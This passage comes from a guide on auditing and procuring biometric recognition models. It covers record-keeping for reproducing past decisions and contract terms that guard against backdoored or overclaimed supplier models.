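An auditor should be able to find out which model, threshold and template produced any past decision. That requires keeping the hashes of the training data and model files, the reasons for removing images, the starting weights, the software version and the random seeds. The operator should also keep the results of failed tests and a record of who approved each stage and when it began.

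The operator can test the records by asking someone outside the project to reproduce ten old decisions from them alone. If the recomputed scores differ by more than rounding error, the records are incomplete. The operator may have had to delete the session images by then, so the check should use test sessions from volunteers who agreed to longer storage.

### What to demand from a supplier

An operator may pay someone else to retrain the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the risk to a buyer who outsources training and checks only that the model performs well on the buyer's data. Most of the backdoored models described earlier would have passed that check.

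Suppliers' own accuracy figures need the same caution. In Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance*, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium says every vendor he has spoken to claimed 99.9% accuracy. He also wants the body that issues a certificate to be clearly separate from the laboratory that runs the tests. Ingenium sells such tests, but Biometric Update reports that NIST's identity guidelines also require independent evaluation of biometrics.

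The contract should require the supplier to:

- identify the datasets, labelling contractors and starting weights, and provide hashes of the data and the finished model;
- hand over the code that defines the network as well as its weights, because an attacker can alter either;
- report errors for each attack type, group and camera, with the number of different masks and people behind each figure;
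- let the operator or an independent laboratory test the exact version that will enter service;
- give notice before any update, and keep the previous version available for withdrawal;
- state which parts of the path from camera to decision it protects, and who pays if customers have to enrol again.

The operator should withhold some of the incident material from the supplier. If the supplier has every image of the attack, its engineers can train the model to recognise those images, and the operator will have no unseen ones left to test whether the model can stop a new mask.

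Some suppliers will refuse, for commercial reasons, to reveal their training data. An independent laboratory could inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether they are complete. If the supplier refuses that too, the operator should either not use the model for high-risk decisions or buy from someone else.
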